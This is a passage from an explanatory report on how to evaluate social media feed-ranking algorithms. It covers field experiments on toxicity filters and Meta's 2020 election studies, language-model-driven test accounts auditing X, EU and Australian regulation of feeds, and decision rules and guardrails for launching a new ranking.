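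Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from what their friends and political allies were arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, although the researchers added the loneliness question only after the first group of participants had finished the six weeks. The effect on symptoms was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. Symptoms rose by 0.21 SD among those who began with worse mental health and by 0.09 SD among the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

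The main result needs to be replicated before a company relies on it. The analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and significant results from small samples tend to overstate the true effect. The estimated harm is also surprisingly large, about half the size of the benefit that another trial found from a six-month therapy app.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers a partial check, because its "Downrank Toxic" version also targeted toxic posts and had a larger sample. That version changed well-being by 0.003 SD (confidence interval about −0.05 to +0.06). But it only moved toxic posts down, so people could still find them by scrolling, and its well-being measure covered good moods and energy, not symptoms. Both results could be right if people lose something only when the posts disappear completely. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting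 users decide whether to open them. A future experiment could compare this with hiding them.

### What Meta and academics tested in 2020

The best-known joint experiments between Meta and outside researchers took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Meta showed a random group of them fewer posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by ranking those posts lower. These posts made up 36% of what the group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The treated group also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. The treatment had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in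 false claims.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported on a test that gave people chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their political attitudes and knowledge did not differ significantly from those of people who kept the usual ranking.

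Meta could not block publication of the 2020 US election studies, and the lead academics controlled the analysis and took no money from the company. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* says Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods. A University of Technology Sydney commentary on a more recent paper by Meta staff and academics, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), notes that the 2020 project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission".

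Meta also changed the feed that served as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election, some designed to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in that period.

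Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had caused the whole 24% fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have lowered the share by only about 22%. The real correction is probably smaller, since the changes covered only part of the three months and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Random assignment still made the comparison fair for late 2020, but Facebook's ranking was unusual then. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knows it is being studied.

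### Why some experiments found effects and others did not

The results disagree less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. The effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was less than a quarter of that size, so the Facebook experiment could easily have missed it.

The experiments also changed different things. Meta's tests changed whose posts people saw, or the order they saw them in, regardless of what the posts contained, while the browser extensions selected posts by their content. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team considers this difference the most likely explanation for the differing results. A chronological feed, for example, removed some uncivil posts but added political ones, and those changes may have offset each other.

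The amount of politics in the feed may matter too. In the ten-day experiment on X, 32% of the posts participants saw were political, and about 11% were both political and hostile. The extension moved nearly all of the hostile ones out of sight. For the median Facebook user in 2020, about 7% of content was political, so most of the like-minded posts that Meta moved down were not about politics.

The length of the experiments does not explain the pattern, because the shortest one found one of the clearest effects and the three-month experiments found none. But Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so their result may include a reaction that would have faded.

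A test that switches an algorithm off could also miss its influence, because the effects of past exposure may persist. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the seven-week experiment on X suspected this had happened in earlier tests on other networks. This could apply to Meta's chronological test, but it fits the ten-day experiment less well, because changing an established feed there did shift people's feelings.

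The Meta results concern political attitudes, so they don't conflict with the Warwick findings on mental health. A feed could leave someone's politics unchanged and still affect how lonely they feel.

### AI agents as test accounts

Researchers have long used automated accounts, known as sock puppets, to see what a platform recommends. Most follow a simple script, such as watching a fixed list of videos. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, GPT-4o, operate the accounts. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, education and political outlook based on US population data, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X.

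For 24 days starting with the 2024 election, each account was scheduled to browse eight times a day, half the time in the ranked "For You" feed and half in the chronological one. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 posts.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Difference in ranked feed | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
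|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −1% | −17% |

The ranked feed increased toxic posts for left-leaning accounts but not detectably for right-leaning ones, a large difference that the average doesn't show. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these figures combine the effect of choosing posts from a wider pool with the effect of ordering them.

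The method can also test whether a platform treats people differently because of who they appear to be. All 80 accounts for a persona followed the same instructions, but some had a different stated age, a name associated with another gender, or an internet address in another place. Among real users, the effects of age and behaviour are hard to separate because older users also tend to click on different things. On average across personas, these changes had almost no reliable effect. But 26 of 252 comparisons for individual personas were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests suggested that effects in opposite directions were cancelling out in the average. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

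The accounts were new, the period was unusually political, and the instructions pushed the model to react to at least one post in five, so a real person with years of history on X might receive quite different posts. For this method, the accounts must behave realistically enough to trigger personalisation, but they don't have to imitate any particular person perfectly.

Even a test account that perfectly imitated a user would measure only exposure. It could record that a feed contains more toxic posts, but not whether they made anyone's life worse. The Warwick filter would have seemed almost completely successful in a test with such accounts, because it removed nearly all the toxic posts, but the people using it reported more anxiety and depression. Evaluators can use automated accounts to find which changes in exposure to investigate, but they then have to study people.

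### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks from their services, including risks to elections, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit each year. But each company writes its own assessment, and the Act does not require it to run an experiment or measure user value in any particular way.

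Article 40 lets researchers who meet certain conditions request data that is publicly accessible on the platform. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study the risks that the Act covers. The European Commission's detailed rules for vetted access took effect in October 2025 and list A/B test results among the data that researchers might request.

In practice, access has been slow and contested. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Act could make independent audits possible if regulators enforced it properly. They also wrote that X and Reddit had become less open and that Facebook had not updated an important research dataset since 2022. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers'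 access.

The Act gives researchers a right to data but doesn't let them change anyone's feed. To learn how a new ranking affects people, they still need volunteers who use a browser extension, a platform willing to cooperate, or the results of an experiment the company has already run.

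## Deciding whether a new ranking is an improvement

Suppose the company behind the video app has finished its tests and, unrealistically, knows how every user fares under both rankings. It measures value as the share of a week's viewing that a user is glad, on Sunday, to have watched. Ranking B raises this score by 0.10 for 90% of users and lowers it by 0.60 for the other 10%. The company still has to decide whether B is an improvement.

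### Five rules for the same result

| Rule | Result for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.60 = +0.03 | B |
| More users gain than lose | 90% gain, 10% lose | B |
| No group may be worse off | 10% of users lose 0.60 | A |
| Losses count double | 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03 | A |
| Highest score for the worst-off users | Depends on where users start | A or B |

For the last rule, suppose the 10% start at 0.90 and everyone else at 0.40. The lowest score falls from 0.40 to 0.30 under B, so A is better. If the 10% start at 0.95 and everyone else at 0.20, the lowest score rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so B is better.

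The case for the average is that a gain matters equally whoever receives it. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the users would expect to be 0.03 better off with B. Gains and losses may also even out over many launches. Suppose the company makes 100 changes, each with a hundredth of B's effects. If a different random 10% of users lose each time, the average still rises by 0.03 in total, and only about 7% of users end up worse off. But if the same 10% lose every time, each of them loses 0.60, as they would if the company launched B all at once. Each change might also be too small for a test to detect.

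The rule against making any group worse off protects people who never agreed to a loss and get nothing in return. The company can't give Tom some of Maya's enjoyment to make up for his bad mornings. But almost any change to a feed will disappoint somebody, so a strict version of the rule would block nearly all of them. The rule also favours whichever ranking the app already uses. If that were B, the rule would forbid switching to A, because the switch would take 0.10 from 90% of users.

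Counting losses double has the same bias, since a switch from B to A would score 0.06 − 0.18 = −0.12. The argument for it is that many small gains may not justify a severe loss, and that people may have built habits around what they lose. But if Tom's score already reflects how bad he feels about his mornings, doubling his loss counts that feeling twice.

Choosing the ranking with the highest score for the worst-off users helps the people who get least from the app. But following this rule strictly would mean rejecting a large gain for 99% of users to prevent a tiny loss for the other 1%.

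### Whether one user's point is worth the same as another's

Adding 0.09 and subtracting 0.06 makes sense only if a point is worth the same to the users who gain as to those who lose. If a point is worth twice as much to the losers, B's average effect is 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03, the same as when losses count double. Comparing the worst-off users makes sense only if a score of 0.30 means the same for everyone. The rule about groups also requires comparing people when the company averages scores within each group. Counting winners and losers avoids the problem because it ignores how much each person gains or loses.

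One remedy is to divide each user's change in score by that user's normal range. Suppose Maya's weekly scores range from 0.20 to 0.90 and Sam's from 0.60 to 0.64. A fall of 0.35 for Maya would then count the same as a fall of 0.02 for Sam, since each is half of that person's range. This is reasonable if Sam uses a narrow part of the scale, but wrong if the app makes little difference to him.

Asking everyone to rate the same description of an imaginary user's week would show who rates strictly, as long as they all understand it the same way. Measures with common units, such as hours of sleep, also help, but they don't remove the problem, because losing an hour matters more to someone who sleeps five hours than to someone who sleeps nine.

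The company can at least report how heavily losses must be weighted before its decision changes. In this example, B has the better average as long as a point lost counts less than 1.5 times as much as a point gained, because 0.09/0.06 = 1.5. Two people who disagree about B can then discuss whether a fall of 0.60 should be weighted above or below 1.5.

### Reporting the spread of results

The company can do none of this if it sees only the average. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) argue that evaluators should report how results vary between users, groups and the people who supply the items, as well as the average.

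An offline test on film ratings compared an existing recommender, which suggests films similar to ones the user has liked, with a proposed replacement that uses matrix factorisation. The researchers hid five ratings from each of 1,500 users and scored each recommender on how high it ranked the hidden films.

| Score | Existing recommender | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 10th percentile | 0.000 | 0.000 |
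| Median | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| 90th percentile | 0.163 | 0.173 |

The replacement's average was higher, though the difference could have been chance (p = 0.071). At least a tenth of users had a score of zero, to three decimal places, with either recommender. An offline test can score both recommenders for the same person, so the researchers also calculated the change for each user. About 30% had a worse score with the replacement.

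The median change was a gain of only 0.00004, about a hundredth of the average gain, so many of the gains and losses may have been too small to notice. With five hidden films per user, some users' scores would also have fallen by chance. A helped-hurt histogram, which shows how many users had each size of gain or loss, is therefore more informative than the 30% figure alone.

The existing system gave women worse recommendations than men, and the replacement closed most or all of that gap without lowering men's average score. When the researchers repeated the test 50 times with different random splits of the data, the overall gain was unstable but the gain for women persisted. In some repetitions, men's scores fell slightly. Ekstrand and colleagues conclude that the replacement may deserve a live test, which a company might not have run if it had looked only at the p-value for the average.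 They also warn against searching through groups until one looks favourable.

Statistical significance can also be a misleading guide to whether users would notice a difference. In an older comparison of search engines, two systems differed by a statistically significant average of 0.003, but no single query changed by more than 0.04, so users would probably not have noticed. Another pair differed by an average of 0.06, which was not significant, although results for individual queries ranged from 0.6 worse to 0.4 better.

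Some later studies also report more than an average. The simulated-city study described earlier reported the share of travellers each recommender left worse off, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge compared effects by party, race and gender. But Ekstrand and colleagues do not say how a company should use a full set of such results to make a decision. They also have no common scale for comparing a gain for users with a loss for the people whose films the system recommends.

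### When two measures disagree

Two measures sometimes disagree because they assume different things about how people use the service. The main score in the film test assumes that after looking at each recommendation, a user has an 80% chance of going on to the next, so the average user looks at five. If the chance is 50%, the average user looks at two, and the existing recommender scores higher than the replacement (0.052 to 0.045). The replacement scores higher once the chance rises above about 72%, where the average user looks at between three and four films.

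The existing recommender seems to be better at putting one good film at the top, while the replacement puts more good films a little further down. An evaluator can decide between them by finding out how far people scroll. If some people look at two films and others at ten, each recommender may suit different users.

When one ranking does better on watch time and another does better on regret, more data won't settle which is better, because each measure can be accurate about something different. The company could combine the measures in a weighted sum, but it would then have to decide how many extra minutes make up for one regretted evening. It could also choose one main measure that fits its standard of value and use the others only to reject changes that do too much damage.

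### Limits on harm

Engineers call the second kind of limit a guardrail. For example, the video app's developers might refuse to launch B if B raises the share of users who sleep less than six hours a night by more than 1 percentage point.

The company also has to decide what counts as evidence that B has stayed within the 1-point limit. Suppose a test estimates a rise of 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.2. If the company blocks only statistically significant rises, B passes because the interval includes zero, even though the test hasn't ruled out a rise above the limit. A stricter rule would launch B only if the whole interval is below 1, which gives the team a reason to run a larger test and get a narrower interval. Under the looser rule, a team can improve its chances of launching a harmful change by running a smaller test, because a wider interval is more likely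 to include zero.

Adding more guardrails creates the same problem as testing more groups. With 20 independent measures, each checked at the 5% level, a harmless change has a 64% chance of failing at least one check. The company should probably limit its guardrails to the few measures that matter most.

A limit on an average can also miss serious harm to a small group. Suppose B raises the share of short sleepers from 10% to 25% among the 5% of users who watch after midnight, and doesn't affect anyone else. The overall share rises by 0.75 points, which is within the limit, but in an app with 10 million users, 75,000 more people would sleep too little.

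A separate limit for late-night viewers would catch this, but only if the company thinks to check them. In the main example, the 10% who lose 0.60 might be spread evenly across all ages and countries. The average in every age group and every country would then rise by 0.03, and B would pass every limit based on those groups. The company can learn from the bounds on the fraction harmed that some people may be losing, but not who they are.

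The company could also set a minimum for the lowest scores. If everyone starts at 0.70 and B leaves the bottom tenth at 0.10, the drop would be obvious. But if the people whose scores fall started at the top, other people's gains can hide the drop.

### Giving each group the ranking that suits it

The company can give different rankings to different users. Suppose 20% of users are late-night viewers. It could keep them on A and give B to the rest. The table shows how well this works if the late-night viewers include all, half or a fifth of the users whom B harms.

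| Share of B's losers who watch late at night | Average effect of B on late-night viewers | Average change if only the others get B | Users who lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.25 | +0.08 | 0% |
| Half | −0.075 | +0.045 | 5% |
| A fifth | +0.03 | +0.024 | 8% |

In the last row, late-night viewing does not predict who loses, since late-night viewers make up a fifth of the population and a fifth of the losers. Keeping them on A still protects a few people, but the average gain is lower than the 0.03 from giving everyone B. In general, withholding B from a group raises the average only if more than one in seven of its members would lose, because six gains of 0.10 exactly offset one loss of 0.60.

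An ordinary A/B test can show whether giving different groups of viewers different rankings is worthwhile on average, although some late-night viewers would not get a ranking that suits them. The groups also have to stay stable, and if the two rankings learn from each other's data, they may not perform as they did in the test.

Some users may object even if the predictions are right. Few people would mind getting a different feed because they watch at night, but many might mind if the reason were their age or sex.

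### Letting users build their own feeds

Another way to avoid a single verdict is to let users decide for themselves. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for doing this on Bluesky, a social network where users can create and share feeds.

A Bonsai user describes the feed they want in ordinary language, such as thoughtful posts by experts on climate policy. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include or leave out. The system collects posts from those sources, and a language model scores how well each post fits. The user also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity affect the order, and can edit any of these settings later.

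Fifteen Bluesky users tried the tool over several weeks. They found new material, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts and felt more in control. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others struggled with. El Malki and colleagues see promise in combining such feeds with engagement-based ones.

The study shows that people can build feeds this way, but not that the feeds were better for them. It had no comparison group, and its fifteen participants, who volunteered to design a feed on a network known for offering that choice, were probably much more interested in controlling their feeds than most people are.

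The main problem with relying on controls is that at most a few percent of people on a typical platform use them. El Malki and colleagues describe many customisation tools as niche, because users have to translate broad wishes into detailed rules and keep adjusting them. In *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) also see poor usability as a major barrier. Their system, Pilot, puts the controls inside the feed so people can adjust it while browsing, and their user study suggests that this increased people's sense of agency.

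People who don't use a control may be happy with their feed, may not know the control exists, or may have concluded that it doesn't work. A company can't tell which from usage figures, so it shouldn't treat non-use as approval. Most volunteers in the digital addiction experiment used the limit-setting tool they received, which suggests that how a platform offers a control strongly affects whether people use it.

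### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. Under the plan described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to send new and existing users a notification asking them to choose a default feed. Users over 16 can choose personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow.

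Under the government's plan, neither option is the default until the user picks one. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents the plan as a switch to chronological defaults, which the government has not proposed. *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (GeekRadar, 2026) points out that the second option determines whose posts appear but not their order, so a platform might still sort them by predicted engagement. The government has announced a 12-month transition, and the communications minister can specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls work.

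At the press conference on the draft law, the Australian Government called this a "neutral choice" and expected many people to pick the algorithm. The Greens, a smaller party whose Senate votes the government needed, wanted a stronger rule. Under that rule, platforms would have needed a user's explicit consent before showing any algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*.

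A rough calculation shows how much the default could matter. Suppose Australians have the same preferences as the Americans in YouGov's 2026 poll, where 46% preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Suppose that people who prefer a chronological feed would choose the accounts they follow, and that only 5% of those who dislike their default change it.

| Rule | Users left with a feed they would not choose |
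|---|---|
| Algorithm unless the user opts out | 46% × 95% = 44% |
| Followed accounts unless the user opts in | 26% × 95% = 25% |
| Everyone has to choose | 0% |

Making everyone choose is clearly the best of these rules if we judge them by stated preference. It also doesn't require predicting who will gain or comparing users' scores. But Tom might sincerely choose the algorithm at lunchtime and regret it at midnight. He might want recommendations during the day and none after 11 p.m., which neither option gives him. A user's choice also doesn't reflect its effects on other people, such as the targets of abusive posts.

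A choice between two feeds also leaves out other rankings that might suit people better than either. Northwestern (2026), whose researcher led the work, describes an experiment on Bluesky in the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Engagement-based ranking increased political content and moral outrage. A chronological feed and an algorithm designed to diversify what people saw both showed them less contentious content while still giving them a positive experience.

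Platforms could also make the alternative unattractive. A journalist at the press conference said that Instagram users in the EU who opt out of the algorithm have to keep opting out. The government replied that it could make rules about the tools and that Australians would be able to choose again whenever they wanted.

People who leave the algorithmic feed will probably use the platform less, as they did in Meta's 2020 test. El Malki and colleagues also cite a long-term group of Twitter users with chronological feeds, who saw about 38% fewer posts a day by November 2021. A similar fall in Australia would not show that the rule had failed, because people may be glad to see fewer posts.

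Researchers also couldn't judge the rule by comparing people who choose different feeds, since those people differ in other ways. They could learn more if a platform sent the notification to a random half of its users a few months early. Suppose 30% of the notified half use the following feed, compared with 5% of the others, and the notified half's average value score is 0.02 higher. If the notification affects the score only by getting people to switch, the average gain for those it caused to switch is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. This estimate doesn't apply to people who would keep the algorithm when asked.

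Beyond feeds, the Act requires platforms to write a risk assessment every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). The feed rule may not last, since the opposition leader has promised to repeal the legislation if his party wins the 2028 election (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026).

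### A plan to write before the test

After seeing the results, a team that wants to launch B can nearly always find a measure, a group or a rule that favours it. Writing down the decision rule beforehand, even in a short plan, makes this much harder.

| What to fix | Question to answer | Example for the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | What counts as good for a user? | What users endorse on reflection |
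| Measures | How will the app measure it, and what else could block the launch? | Share of the week's viewing that users are glad of on Sunday; a guardrail on short sleep |
| Groups | Whose results will the company check separately? | Late-night viewers, under-25s and new users, all defined by data from before the test |
| Time horizon | When will the company decide, and how long will it keep checking? | A decision after three months; 2% of users stay on A for a year |
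| Harm limit | How large a loss would stop the launch? | The 95% interval must rule out a fall of more than 0.05 in any listed group |
| Who decides | Who applies the rule, and who can override it? | A panel that includes people from outside the ranking team; any override needs written reasons |

The plan also has to fit the number of late-night viewers the app has. If weekly scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, estimating B's effect on this group to within 0.02 takes about 1,700 survey answers from the group under each ranking. At a 2% response rate, the app would have to send about 86,000 surveys for each ranking. If it has too few late-night viewers for that, it can run the test longer or accept a less precise estimate, but it should choose before seeing any results.

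In the example at the start of this section, B fails the plan if all the users it serves worse are late-night viewers. The overall average rises by 0.03, but the late-night viewers' average falls by 0.25, five times the limit. The panel could then consider giving B only to everyone else, which would need its own test. It could also override the limit, but would have to explain in writing why the other users' gains justify the loss.
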